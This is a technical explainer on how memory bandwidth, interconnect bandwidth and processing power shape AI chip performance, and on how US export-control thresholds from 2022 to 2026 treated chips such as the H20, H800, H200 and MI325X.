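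An operator can avoid the problem by spreading the model over several chips. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves 570 for caches, enough for about 800 answers. That is more than enough for arithmetic to become the limit on processing the parameters, but the chips then have to exchange data for every token.

NVIDIA (2023) used this effect of capacity to advertise the H200. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory (141 gigabytes) and higher bandwidth (4.8 terabytes a second). NVIDIA tested Llama 2 70B with 2,000-token prompts and 128-token answers, using a batch of 8 on one H100 and 32 on one H200. At 8 bits, the model and 32 caches would need about 92 gigabytes, more than an H100 can hold.

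### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters for each token. At 16 bits per parameter, generating a token for a single user requires reading about 6 gigabytes rather than 62, which raises the H100's limit to about 560 tokens a second. The memory still has to hold the whole model, because the next token may need different experts.

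With a large batch, different answers use different experts, so the chip reads nearly all of the experts at each step but applies each parameter to only about a tenth of the answers. The batch therefore has to be about ten times as large, roughly 3,000 answers, before the H100's arithmetic becomes the limit. Ma and Patterson conclude that mixture-of-experts designs make training cheaper for a given quality but place greater demands on memory and communication during inference.

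### Reading the prompt

In prefill, the chip applies each parameter to every token of the prompt, so a long prompt raises arithmetic intensity just as a large batch does. Arithmetic becomes the limit at a prompt length of about 300 tokens on the H100 and about 40 on the H20. Most documents that people ask a chatbot to summarize are far longer.

Processing a 2,000-token prompt takes the 70-billion-parameter model about 280 trillion operations. At peak 8-bit rates, the H100 finishes them in 0.14 seconds and the H20 in 0.95. The H20 then generates each output token about 3.4 milliseconds faster than the H100, so for a single user it catches up after around 240 tokens and finishes longer outputs first. This favours the H20 for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

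Ma and Patterson write that prefill and decode often run on different servers, so a company could read prompts on chips with high TPP and generate answers on chips with high memory bandwidth. They also mention diffusion language models, which produce all of a text's tokens together and then refine them over several rounds. These models increase the demand for arithmetic but not for memory, so if they replaced today's models, TPP would become a better guide to inference speed.

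### Measurements from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning teaches a language model by having it write many answers to a problem, scoring them, and adjusting the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The chips therefore spend much of their training time on decode. Yang and colleagues ran three such workloads on H100s that alternated between writing answers and adjusting parameters, and writing took 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

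The H100's Tensor Cores were active only 10 per cent of the time while the model was writing, compared with 56 per cent while the software was adjusting the parameters. Memory bandwidth does not explain all of this idleness. The processing blocks had work loaded for just 53 per cent of the writing phase, partly because decode consists of hundreds of tiny tasks. The batch also shrinks as shorter answers finish, until the chip is working on only a few long ones.

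Yang and colleagues then ran both jobs on each chip at once. Tensor Core activity rose from 10 to 51 per cent, while memory traffic rose much less. Across three types of chip, running the jobs together was 1.10 to 1.26 times as fast as running them in turn. The experiment supports the view that decode leaves a lot of arithmetic capacity unused, although speed increased far less than Tensor Core activity did.

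*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the H20 with the H800, NVIDIA's earlier chip for China, and found the H20 2.72 times as cost-efficient at generating text and the H800 3.12 times as cost-efficient at training. The H20's advantage came mostly from its price, assumed to be $1.85 an hour to rent, compared with $5.28 for the H800. The costs per token imply that one H20 generated about 95 per cent as much text per hour as one H800. They also imply that the H800 was almost nine times as fast in training, a wider gap than the 6.7 times expected from TPP.

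An H20 was nearly as fast as an H800, which has more than six times its TPP, but a model based only on memory bandwidth would have predicted that the H20 was faster. The result also does not transfer directly to the H100, because Yan and colleagues describe the H800's memory bandwidth as limited. They compared 32 H800s, 88 H20s and a mixture of 24 of each, which all cost about the same to rent. The mixture, with the H20s generating text and the H800s training, cut the running time by a factor of at least 1.49.

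### Why memory became a controlled item

Until December 2024, entry 3A090 covered finished AI chips but not the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside them, so a Chinese company could import HBM and package it with a processor made in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed this route with a new classification, 3A090.c. The agency argued that a faster processor needs more memory capacity and bandwidth to reach its full speed, and that AI chips made in China depended on imported HBM. It aimed to slow China's attempts to produce its own advanced AI chips.

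The control applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Exporters calculate this by dividing a stack's bandwidth by its area. If the stack comes in a package, they use the bandwidth and area of the whole package. The agency chose density, as it did in its rules on processors, because chipmakers could get around a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

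The table uses Ma and Patterson's bandwidths for each generation of HBM. The densities are based on an illustrative stack area of 100 square millimetres, since real stacks vary.

| Generation | Year introduced | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Density at 100 mm² (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 | 1.3 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 3.1 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 4.6 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 8.2 |
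| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 12.5 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 20.5 |

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit. Spreading the memory over a larger package to avoid the limit would be impractical. A stack of HBM3 running at full speed would need a package of about 410 square millimetres, half the area of the H100's processor, to bring its density down to 2. The control also covers DRAM that does not follow the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by designing a slightly different stack. It also applies to many stacks made outside the United States with US technology.

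Licence applications from companies headquartered in China face a presumption of denial. An exception lets US and allied companies send memory with a density below 3.3 to certain packaging sites, even in China, if they track the stacks and report unresolved discrepancies.

The classification covers memory only until someone builds it into a processor package. After that, the rules for finished AI chips apply, which depend on the chip's TPP and performance density. The HBM in an H20 was therefore outside 3A090.c, although the same stacks shipped separately to a Chinese chipmaker would have needed a licence. The classification still exists under the November 2026 rule, but the National Law Review notes that the new control on data centres leaves it out. That control counts only processing performance, which a memory stack doesn't have on its own.

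## Interconnect bandwidth: how fast chips exchange data

In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines interconnect bandwidth as the aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs. The total includes the connection to the rest of the server but leaves out bandwidth to other chips in the same package.

For the H100 SXM, an exporter would add the two-way rates of NVLink (900 gigabytes a second) and PCIe (128), for a total of 1,028. NVIDIA made the H800 to fit under the 2022 export rule's limit of 600 gigabytes a second. The H800's NVLink runs at 400 and its PCIe connection is the same, so its total is 528.

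### One chip, several figures

A single chip can have many correct figures, and the H800 is a good example. Most of its figures in the table come from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The first figure is the sum above.

| Figure for one H800 | GB/s | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal interconnect bandwidth | 528 | NVLink and PCIe, both directions |
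| NVLink, advertised | 400 | Links within a server, both directions |
| NVLink, one way | 200 | Links within a server |
| NVLink, one way, achieved | about 160 | The same links in practice |
| Network card, one way | 50 | Link to other servers |
| Network card, one way, effective | 40 | The same link, allowing for delays and small messages |

A chip that only sends data can use only half of a two-way bandwidth figure. The units can also differ. The "400G" network card in the table carries 400 gigabits a second each way, which is 50 gigabytes. NVLink's 400 is in gigabytes a second and combines both directions, so it carries 200 gigabytes each way, four times as much as the card.

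PCIe bandwidth figures also sometimes count one direction and sometimes both. In *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on the network traffic of AI training, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) give PCIe 6.0 a nominal bandwidth of 128 gigabytes a second in one direction. The H100's older PCIe connection is also listed at 128 gigabytes a second, but that figure counts both directions, so PCIe 6.0 is twice as fast. They estimate that addresses, error checks and other overhead add 5 to 10 per cent to the data on a PCIe link.

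The network card doesn't count toward the chip's legal total, because it is a separate device that the chip normally reaches through PCIe. The PCIe link also carries other traffic, and Zhao and colleagues warn that moving an attention cache from the server's main memory to the chip can fill the link and delay messages to other servers.

### Traffic inside the package

Data exchanged between chips inside one package does not legally count as interconnect bandwidth, so a manufacturer can lower the counted figure by packaging chips together. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, consists of two dies that exchange up to 540 gigabytes a second inside the package, according to *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for Huawei's systems. If Huawei sold the dies as two separate packages with the same link between them, the 540 gigabytes a second would count towards each package's interconnect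 bandwidth.

Del Sozzo and colleagues write that in older two-die products such as the K80, NVIDIA connected the dies through a relatively slow link on the circuit board. In the B200, the link is inside the package, so it is much faster and isn't counted as interconnect bandwidth.

Zhao and colleagues recommend integrating network cards into the processor's package. They also see promise in wafer-scale integration, which makes one product from a whole wafer of silicon. Such a product could move enormous amounts of data internally but have only modest interconnect bandwidth under the legal definition.

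### How developers divide the work

Developers can divide the training of a large model among chips in several ways, and each produces different traffic between the chips. Avesani and colleagues calculate how much traffic each method produces when eight chips train a small model similar to GPT-2, with 128 million parameters in 12 layers.

In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. Each chip calculates its own gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. Before each update, the chips add their gradients together so that all the copies change in the same way. With one 16-bit gradient per parameter, the chips combine 256 megabytes per update.

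In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results, called activations, to the chip with the next layers. In the example, the chips process 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens and represent each token as 768 numbers. Each chip passes on about 50 megabytes, and the same amount travels back when the software calculates the gradients. Chips later in the line must wait for the first results to reach them, and this idle time is called a bubble. Splitting the batch into smaller pieces shortens the bubble but doesn't change the total traffic.

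In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of each layer. They have to combine partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In the example, each exchange covers 50 megabytes, so the 48 exchanges for 12 layers total 2.4 gigabytes per batch.

Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over many chips. Each token's activations travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back. Since any token may need any expert, every chip must be able to send data to every other chip, in what is called an all-to-all exchange.

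Large training runs combine these methods. Developers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server, where the links are fastest, and use pipeline and data parallelism between servers.

### A worked all-reduce

Both data and tensor parallelism use an operation called all-reduce, which adds up lists of numbers held by several chips and gives every chip the total. In the simplest version, each chip sends its whole list to every other chip, so with eight chips, each one sends its list seven times.

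A ring all-reduce needs much less. The software arranges N chips in a ring and cuts each chip's list into N chunks. Each chip sends one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers for that chunk and forwards the sum, as *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) describes for NVIDIA's communication software. After N − 1 steps, each chip holds the finished total for one chunk. The chips then pass the finished chunks around the ring for another N − 1 steps. In all, each chip sends 2(N − 1) chunks, so:

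Data sent per chip = 2(N − 1)/N × size of the list

The factor is 1.75 for eight chips and just under 2 for a thousand, so traffic per chip hardly grows with cluster size. Patarasuk and a colleague proved in 2009 that no all-reduce method needs less bandwidth, according to *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020).

For example, a model with 4 billion parameters has a training state of 64 gigabytes, which fits on one H100. Its gradients take up 8 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so with eight chips in data parallelism, each chip sends 14 gigabytes and receives 14 gigabytes at the same time. The one-way rates therefore apply, which are 450 gigabytes a second for the H100's NVLink and 200 for the H800's.

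The second row of the table is for tensor parallelism. Groups of eight chips share each layer of Llama 2 70B and process 4,096 tokens at a time. The model represents a token as 8,192 numbers, so each all-reduce covers 67 megabytes and each chip sends 117 megabytes.

| Time for one all-reduce among eight chips | H100 NVLink (900 GB/s both ways) | H800 NVLink (400 GB/s both ways) | Network card (50 GB/s one way) |
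|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB of gradients | 31 ms | 70 ms | 280 ms |
| 67 MB of activations | 0.26 ms | 0.59 ms | 2.3 ms |

The H800 takes 2.25 times as long in both rows, but the effect on training speed differs greatly between them. If each chip in the first example processes 65,536 tokens between updates, the arithmetic takes at least 1.6 seconds. The H800's slower links lengthen that by about 2 per cent.

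In the second example, the arithmetic for one layer, forward and backward, takes 2.7 milliseconds at the peak rate. The four all-reduces add 1.0 millisecond on H100s and 2.3 on H800s. If calculation and communication don't overlap, the H800s take about 35 per cent longer, although the two chips have the same TPP. If the arithmetic ran at half its peak rate, the difference would shrink to 20 per cent. Over network cards, the all-reduces would take more than three times as long as the arithmetic, so developers keep tensor parallelism inside the server.

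Bandwidth also doesn't measure latency, the delay before data begins to arrive. Zhao and colleagues measured a latency of 2.8 microseconds for a tiny message between servers on the same InfiniBand switch and 3.33 microseconds over NVLink, even though NVLink has four times the bandwidth. A ring of 1,024 chips needs 2,046 steps, so at 3 microseconds a step the delays total about 6 milliseconds. For small messages, software often arranges the chips in a tree, which needs only about 20 steps.

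### How DeepSeek trained on chips with slower links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The engineers gave every chip its own 400-gigabit network card to make up for some of the lost NVLink bandwidth, and designed the software and the model around the links.

DeepSeek's engineers trained DeepSeek-V3 without tensor parallelism. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), they combined 16-way pipeline parallelism, 64-way expert parallelism across eight servers, and data parallelism. Each chip has to hold more data without tensor parallelism, so the engineers saved memory elsewhere, for example by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed.

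With expert parallelism across servers, the chips needed about as much time to exchange data as to calculate, so doing one after the other would have left the arithmetic units idle about half the time. The engineers developed a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds data into the pipeline from both ends and calculates with one batch while another is in transit. It required two copies of the model's parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) cites later work in which researchers removed the second copy by dropping the two-way feed.

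The engineers also restricted which experts the model can combine. V3 picks eight experts for each token, and these could be on eight different servers, so DeepSeek limited the choice to experts on at most four. A chip sends each of those servers one copy of the token over InfiniBand, and NVLink distributes it to the right chips within the server. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers, but the model can no longer combine experts freely. The engineers also sent activations to the experts as 8-bit numbers, half the usual size, but kept 16 bits for the results on the way back.

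Managing this traffic occupied up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks during training, or about 15 per cent of the hardware that produces its TPP. Zhao and colleagues recommend that chip designers add separate hardware for communication. Bubbles also remained, taking up about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step.

The cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day, so V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take about 54 days. Slower links didn't prevent DeepSeek from training a large model, but it is harder to tell how much they slowed the training, because DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s. The workaround suited a mixture-of-experts model, and a developer who relied on tensor parallelism would probably have lost more time.

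### Links and the speed of answers

Interconnect bandwidth can also limit inference. Zhao and colleagues calculate the maximum speed at which V3 could generate text if every chip held one expert and processed 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, including one that all tokens share. Sending a token to each expert takes about 7,000 bytes, and returning the result takes about 14,000. The exchange therefore moves about 6 megabytes per chip in each layer, which takes 121 microseconds over a network card.

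If the chip does the arithmetic for one batch while exchanging data for another, the arithmetic adds no time and each layer takes 242 microseconds. With 61 layers, a token takes 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens a second. For NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips at 900 gigabytes a second each way, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second. Nobody has tested that figure, and it ignores most real delays.

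Memory is not the bottleneck in this arrangement. An expert in V3 has roughly 43 million parameters per layer. At 8 bits per parameter, an H100 could read them in about 13 microseconds.

DeepSeek used groups of 144 H800s in 18 servers for decoding, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Much of the traffic in such a group has to use the slower network between servers.

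### Huawei's large linked systems

Huawei instead uses optical links to join many weaker chips into one fast network. Its CloudMatrix384 has 384 Ascend 910C chips in 48 servers across 12 racks. *StrataCL* describes two levels of switches, one connecting the eight chips in each server and the other connecting the servers. According to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), the network links every processor to every other with several times the bandwidth of RoCE, a fast type of Ethernet network. A 144-chip group like DeepSeek's would fit inside one CloudMatrix384.

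Each 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second. The 384 chips together have about 49 terabytes of memory and 1,200 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The 910C's TPP is below the H200's 15,832, so the system's total is below 6.1 million. A system of 72 chips with the B200's TPP of 36,000 has a total of 2.6 million. Huawei can therefore offer up to 2.3 times as much processing power in one linked system, but needs more than five times as many chips.

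The extra chips, switches and cables use electricity, and each can fail. Zhao and colleagues write that fast links are prone to brief disconnections and that one failed chip can force a costly restart of a training run. Such a failure becomes more likely as the system grows.

### Why link speeds don't add up

An analyst can add up the TPP of all the chips in a cluster, but adding up their interconnect bandwidth gives a misleading total. Sixteen H100s in two ordinary servers can send 7,200 gigabytes a second over NVLink, yet none of that data crosses from one server to the other. If each chip has a 400-gigabit network card, the servers can exchange only 400 gigabytes a second each way.

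Bisection bandwidth is a better measure. Engineers divide the cluster in half and add up the capacity of the links between the halves, choosing the division with the lowest total. For the sixteen H100s, this gives 400 gigabytes a second each way.

Bisection bandwidth depends on the topology, the pattern in which links connect the chips. Suppose 1,024 chips can each send 50 gigabytes a second. If switches let every chip send to any other at full speed, the 512 chips in one half can send 25,600 gigabytes a second to the other half. If each chip instead has direct links to two neighbours in a ring, only two links connect the halves, and together they carry 50 gigabytes a second.

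An all-to-all exchange where each chip spreads one gigabyte evenly over all the others takes about 20 milliseconds on the switched network and about 5 seconds on the ring. But a ring all-reduce would run well on either, because each chip sends only to its neighbour. Low bisection bandwidth is therefore a much bigger problem for expert parallelism than for data parallelism.

High bisection bandwidth is expensive. A common design is the fat tree, in which each switch below the top layer has as much capacity towards the next layer as towards the chips. With 64-port switches, a two-layer fat tree can connect 2,048 network cards using 96 switches. A third layer raises the maximum to 65,536 cards, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that it also raises the cost per connection from $4,390 to $7,500.

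DeepSeek avoided the third layer by building eight separate two-layer networks, one for each card in a server. This design could connect 16,384 chips at the lower price, although DeepSeek deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". Data moving between networks makes an extra hop inside a server. In a test, V3 trained at practically the same speed on this network as on a conventional one.

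Even bisection bandwidth is a theoretical maximum. AI training produces a few very large data flows, and the default routing in many Ethernet networks can put several of them on the same link while other links stay idle. Zhao and colleagues found that this severely slowed communication, and that spreading the data over many paths worked much better.

### Training across distant sites

Links between data centres are usually far slower than those inside them, and distance adds delay. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. In the Llama 2 70B example, the chips need a new all-reduce after every 0.7 milliseconds of arithmetic, so with tensor parallelism over that distance they would spend most of their time waiting for data.

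Data parallelism is much easier to spread across distant sites. Suppose two sites train copies of the 4-billion-parameter model and share a line that carries 100 gigabits a second each way. Each site sends 8 gigabytes of gradients per update, which takes 0.64 seconds. That is still a serious delay if the arithmetic between updates takes 1.6 seconds.

Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo reduce the traffic between sites by letting each site make many updates on its own before the sites combine their changes. If they do this every 100 updates, the same transfer adds 0.64 seconds to 160 seconds of arithmetic, or 0.4 per cent. However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. Each site still needs fast links between its own chips if the model is too large for one chip.

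A slow connection between two data centres is weak evidence that they work separately. The November 2026 rule on remote access counts such sites together as "linked data centers", according to the National Law Review.

Reinforcement learning is also fairly easy to divide between sites, because the chips that write answers and the chips that adjust the parameters can work separately, as the H20s and H800s did in the experiment by Yan and colleagues. The first group sends finished text, which is very small, and the second sends back new parameters. For Llama 2 70B at 16 bits, each set of parameters is 140 gigabytes and takes about 11 seconds to send on the same line.

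## Thresholds on single chips, and how designers responded

Between 2022 and 2026 the US government applied four tests to AI chips bound for China, each using a different mix of processing power, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. After each of the first two, NVIDIA released chips just within the limits. How a test combined these measures mattered as much as its thresholds, because it determined which specifications a designer had to reduce.

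### October 2022: processing power and links

Under the first test, a chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its external connections could transfer at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, this stopped NVIDIA from selling the A100 and H100 there. The A100's TPP of 4,992 was 4 per cent over the limit, while the H100's was more than three times the limit.

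A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so a designer could avoid the rule by staying under either one. For the A800 and H800, NVIDIA kept the full TPP of the A100 and H100 but cut the NVLink rate to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 therefore needed no licence, even though its TPP was 3.3 times the limit.

According to CSET, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek later trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which supports that view, although its engineers had to design the model and software around the slow links.

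Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that if the 2022 test had stayed in force, the best chip on the US market in 2025 would have had 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip NVIDIA could export without a licence. Under the stricter test that replaced it, the ratio was 23.6.

### October 2023: processing power and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect limit in October 2023. NVIDIA had designed the A800 and H800 for China to stay below that limit, so removing it brought both chips under export controls without any change to the TPP limit of 4,800. The removal also made classification easier, since exporters no longer had to calculate the combined speed of a chip's connections. Commenters had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. The Bureau disagreed, but rewrote the entry partly to simplify the calculations.

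Without the interconnect limit, a buyer could still combine many chips that each had a TPP just under 4,800. CSET suggests that officials wanted to lower the limit to 1,600 for this reason, but that a limit of 1,600 on its own would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips. Officials added performance density to separate new, efficient designs from old ones.

The table shows how the two measures combine for chips that a company designs or markets for data centres.

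| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence |
| 1,600 to 4,799 | 5.92 or more | Full licence |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to the government |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to the government |
| All other values | All other values | None under this test |

"Advance notice" is a simplified name for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter applies at least 25 days before shipping, and CSET calls the result an expedited licence.

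A quarter of an H100 would still need a full licence, because dividing a chip does not lower its density. A tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of 1,583 and need no licence, but a customer would have to connect ten packages, each with its own memory, to replace one H100.

A designer can also lower the density by using more silicon for the same speed. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,799 avoids both kinds of licence if its density is below 1.6. That takes at least 3,000 square millimetres of processor silicon, almost four times the area of the H100's processor, which would make the chip expensive to produce.

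NVIDIA designed the H20 for a different part of the table. Its TPP is about 2,368, 1.3 per cent below 2,400, and its density is 2.9, 9 per cent below 3.2. A TPP of 2,400 would have moved the chip into the third row. The 2023 test did not cover memory or links, so NVIDIA could keep both high. Del Sozzo and colleagues name the H20, the L20 and the L2 as the fastest NVIDIA chips exportable under these limits.

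Designers mostly adapt chips to this test by switching parts off. In a second analysis, covering more than 900 AI chip products, CSET explains that NVIDIA disabled links or computing cores to produce the A800, H800, H20, L20 and L2, and that Intel made Chinese versions of its Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 chips in the same way. This costs far less than developing a new chip and lets designers respond quickly to a new rule.

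A threshold determines whether an exporter needs a licence, but how officials treat the application depends on the buyer and destination. The 2022 rule applied to China and Macau, and the 2023 rule added 43 more countries. Under the 2023 rule, CSET expected officials to deny an H100 licence for Alibaba's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia and to approve one for the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company.

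### Gaming chips and ordinary processors

A TPP limit of 1,600 alone would have been too broad. It would have covered NVIDIA's V100, a data-centre chip, six years after its launch in 2017. The V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,000. Its processor has an area of 815 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.5, too low to need a licence under the combined test.

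Performance density does not distinguish gaming chips from data-centre chips, because companies make the latest gaming chips with advanced processes too. The 2023 rule therefore treats chips not meant for data centres more lightly. Exporters never need a full licence for them, and need to give advance notice only if the chip's TPP is at least 4,800. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, was above that level, and NVIDIA replaced it in China with the RTX 4090D, which has fewer active cores.

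Officials and lawyers decide whether a chip is for data centres by looking at its features and how the company markets it. For instance, a socket for high-bandwidth connections counts as a data-centre feature. This is the least precise part of the test, since two products with identical silicon can receive different treatment if the company markets them differently.

Designers have started to build matrix-multiplication units into CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, so that customers can run AI models without a separate chip. CSET identified three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 chip as possibly needing a full licence for export to China, and 13 Intel Xeon processors as possibly needing advance notice. CSET doubts that the Bureau of Industry and Security intended this, since the agency did not list general-purpose processors among the chips it meant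 to cover.

CPU makers rarely publish the operation rates that TPP requires, so exporters have to calculate them, and the result depends on which clock speed they use. A hypothetical CPU has 64 cores that each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per tick, on 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. At a boost clock of 3 gigahertz, its TPP is 3,146 and its density is 2.1, so it needs advance notice. At a base clock of 2.2 gigahertz, its TPP is 2,307 and its density is 1.5, so it needs neither advance notice nor a licence. CSET used the boost clock where it could, but asked the agency to issue guidance on which clock speed to use.

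If export controls cover CPUs, Chinese companies that fear losing access to US processors may switch to domestic ones, and Intel earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China. But CPUs can run finished AI models, so exempting them could free China's scarcer AI chips for training new ones. CSET expects US companies to disable the matrix units in products for China, in which case the choice may make little practical difference. Intel had already disabled a related feature in some consumer processors, first through an internal software setting and later by permanently altering the hardware.

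### April 2025: memory and link speed

The US government restricted H20 exports to China without changing the published limits. In a securities filing, NVIDIA reported that officials had told it on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China or to companies headquartered there. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer.

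This test ignores TPP, which was low on the H20, and targets the specifications NVIDIA had not reduced. The H20 decodes so quickly because its memory bandwidth is higher than the H100's. On memory alone, the H20 would need a licence under the new test and the H100 would not, although the H100 has 6.7 times the TPP. Leaving out the H100 had no practical effect, because it already needed a licence under the 2023 test.

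In NVIDIA's description, the H20 itself is the limit, so its memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes a second was enough to trigger the requirement. The phrase "combination thereof" doesn't specify how to combine memory and interconnect bandwidth. If it means their sum, a designer could not avoid the requirement by slowing the memory and speeding up the links by the same amount.

Fortune (2025) reported that AMD faced the same problem with its MI308 chip. NVIDIA had built the H20 to fit the published limits but still lost its market for the chip within days. It expected the change to cost up to $5.5 billion, and later recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and orders it could not cancel (NVIDIA, 2025). The charge was about as large as that quarter's H20 sales of $4.6 billion. In July 2025 NVIDIA announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20 after all.

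The October 2023 limits remained in place throughout. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the same figures (4,800, 1,600 and 5.92) in its account of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 measure that would have required licences for these chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

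### January 2026: limits for a different decision

The January 2026 rule sets higher limits that determine how officials review a licence application. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more still needs a licence for China. If its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials can now review the application case by case. Otherwise they start from a presumption of denial.

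A chip qualifies only if it is under both limits. NVIDIA's B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000, so it cannot qualify however much NVIDIA slows its memory. Under the 2022 test, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so a designer could avoid the requirement by reducing either specification below its limit.

The rule includes two obstacles to cutting down a newer chip until it fits under both limits, as NVIDIA did with the H20. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule was published. The amount an exporter may sell to China also depends on how much of the same product it has sold to US customers, so it could not sell any of a version made only for China.

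The rule covers only exports from the United States. For chips sent from any other country, officials still start from a presumption of denial, so a company that has its chips made in Taiwan needs to bring them to the United States first. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the government also attached a 25 per cent fee when it agreed to H200 sales in December 2025. They calculate that replacing the H20 with the H200 as the best exportable chip cuts the gap in TPP per dollar from 5.16 to 2.57, so a Chinese buyer gets about twice as much processing power for the same money.

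### Three chips under the four tests

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second and the same NVLink bandwidth as the H100, 900 gigabytes a second. It reaches both limits in the 2022 test. Its TPP is well over the 4,800 limit in the 2023 test, so its density doesn't matter. Its memory is faster than the H20's, so it also matches the description in the April 2025 notice. It is about a quarter below each of the January 2026 limits and can get case-by-case review.

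AMD's MI325X is much closer to those limits. AMD lists 1,307 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1 per cent below the limit. The chip's listed memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second is 8 per cent below the limit. The agency names the MI325X as an example of an eligible chip, so officials may well have chosen a TPP limit of 21,000 with it in mind. Its links to other chips have a total bandwidth of 896 gigabytes a second, so it would have needed a licence under the 2022 test as well.

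The results for the H20 are almost the reverse. Its TPP of 2,368 is too low to meet the 2022 test, whatever the speed of its links, and it avoids the 2023 test by the narrow margins described above. The 2025 notice covers it by name. It is well under both numerical limits in the 2026 rule, but NVIDIA made it mainly for export and may have sold few or none in the United States. It could therefore fail the rule's other conditions, even though the much more powerful H200 can meet them.

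| Test | H20 | H200 | MI325X |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: TPP of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| October 2023: TPP and density | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| April 2025: H20's memory or link speed | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| January 2026: TPP under 21,000 and memory under 6,500 GB/s | Under both limits | Under both limits | Under both limits |

### Checking the specifications

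Until January 2026, a chip's classification depended mostly on what its designer had published. An exporter that wants case-by-case review now has to report five specifications to the Bureau of Industry and Security: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the DRAM inside the package, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. Only TPP and total DRAM bandwidth have limits. The other three figures could help officials notice a false claim, since a chip that draws far more power than expected for its stated TPP may have more processing power than the exporter reported.

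An independent laboratory then checks every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and earn nothing from the export except its fee. No company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. It must be able to confirm that the processing power, the two bandwidths and the memory capacity are at or below the figures in the application, a list that omits power consumption. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to the agency, which can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters who use a disqualified laboratory lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

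TPP is hard to measure because it is a theoretical maximum. Suppose an exporter claims a peak of 990 trillion operations a second. If a laboratory measures 1,100 trillion, the claim is false. If it measures 700 trillion, the true peak could still be 990 trillion or 1,200 trillion, because the test program may be inefficient. To be more certain, the laboratory would need to count the active cores and check their clock speed and how many operations each performs per tick. Memory capacity is much easier to confirm.

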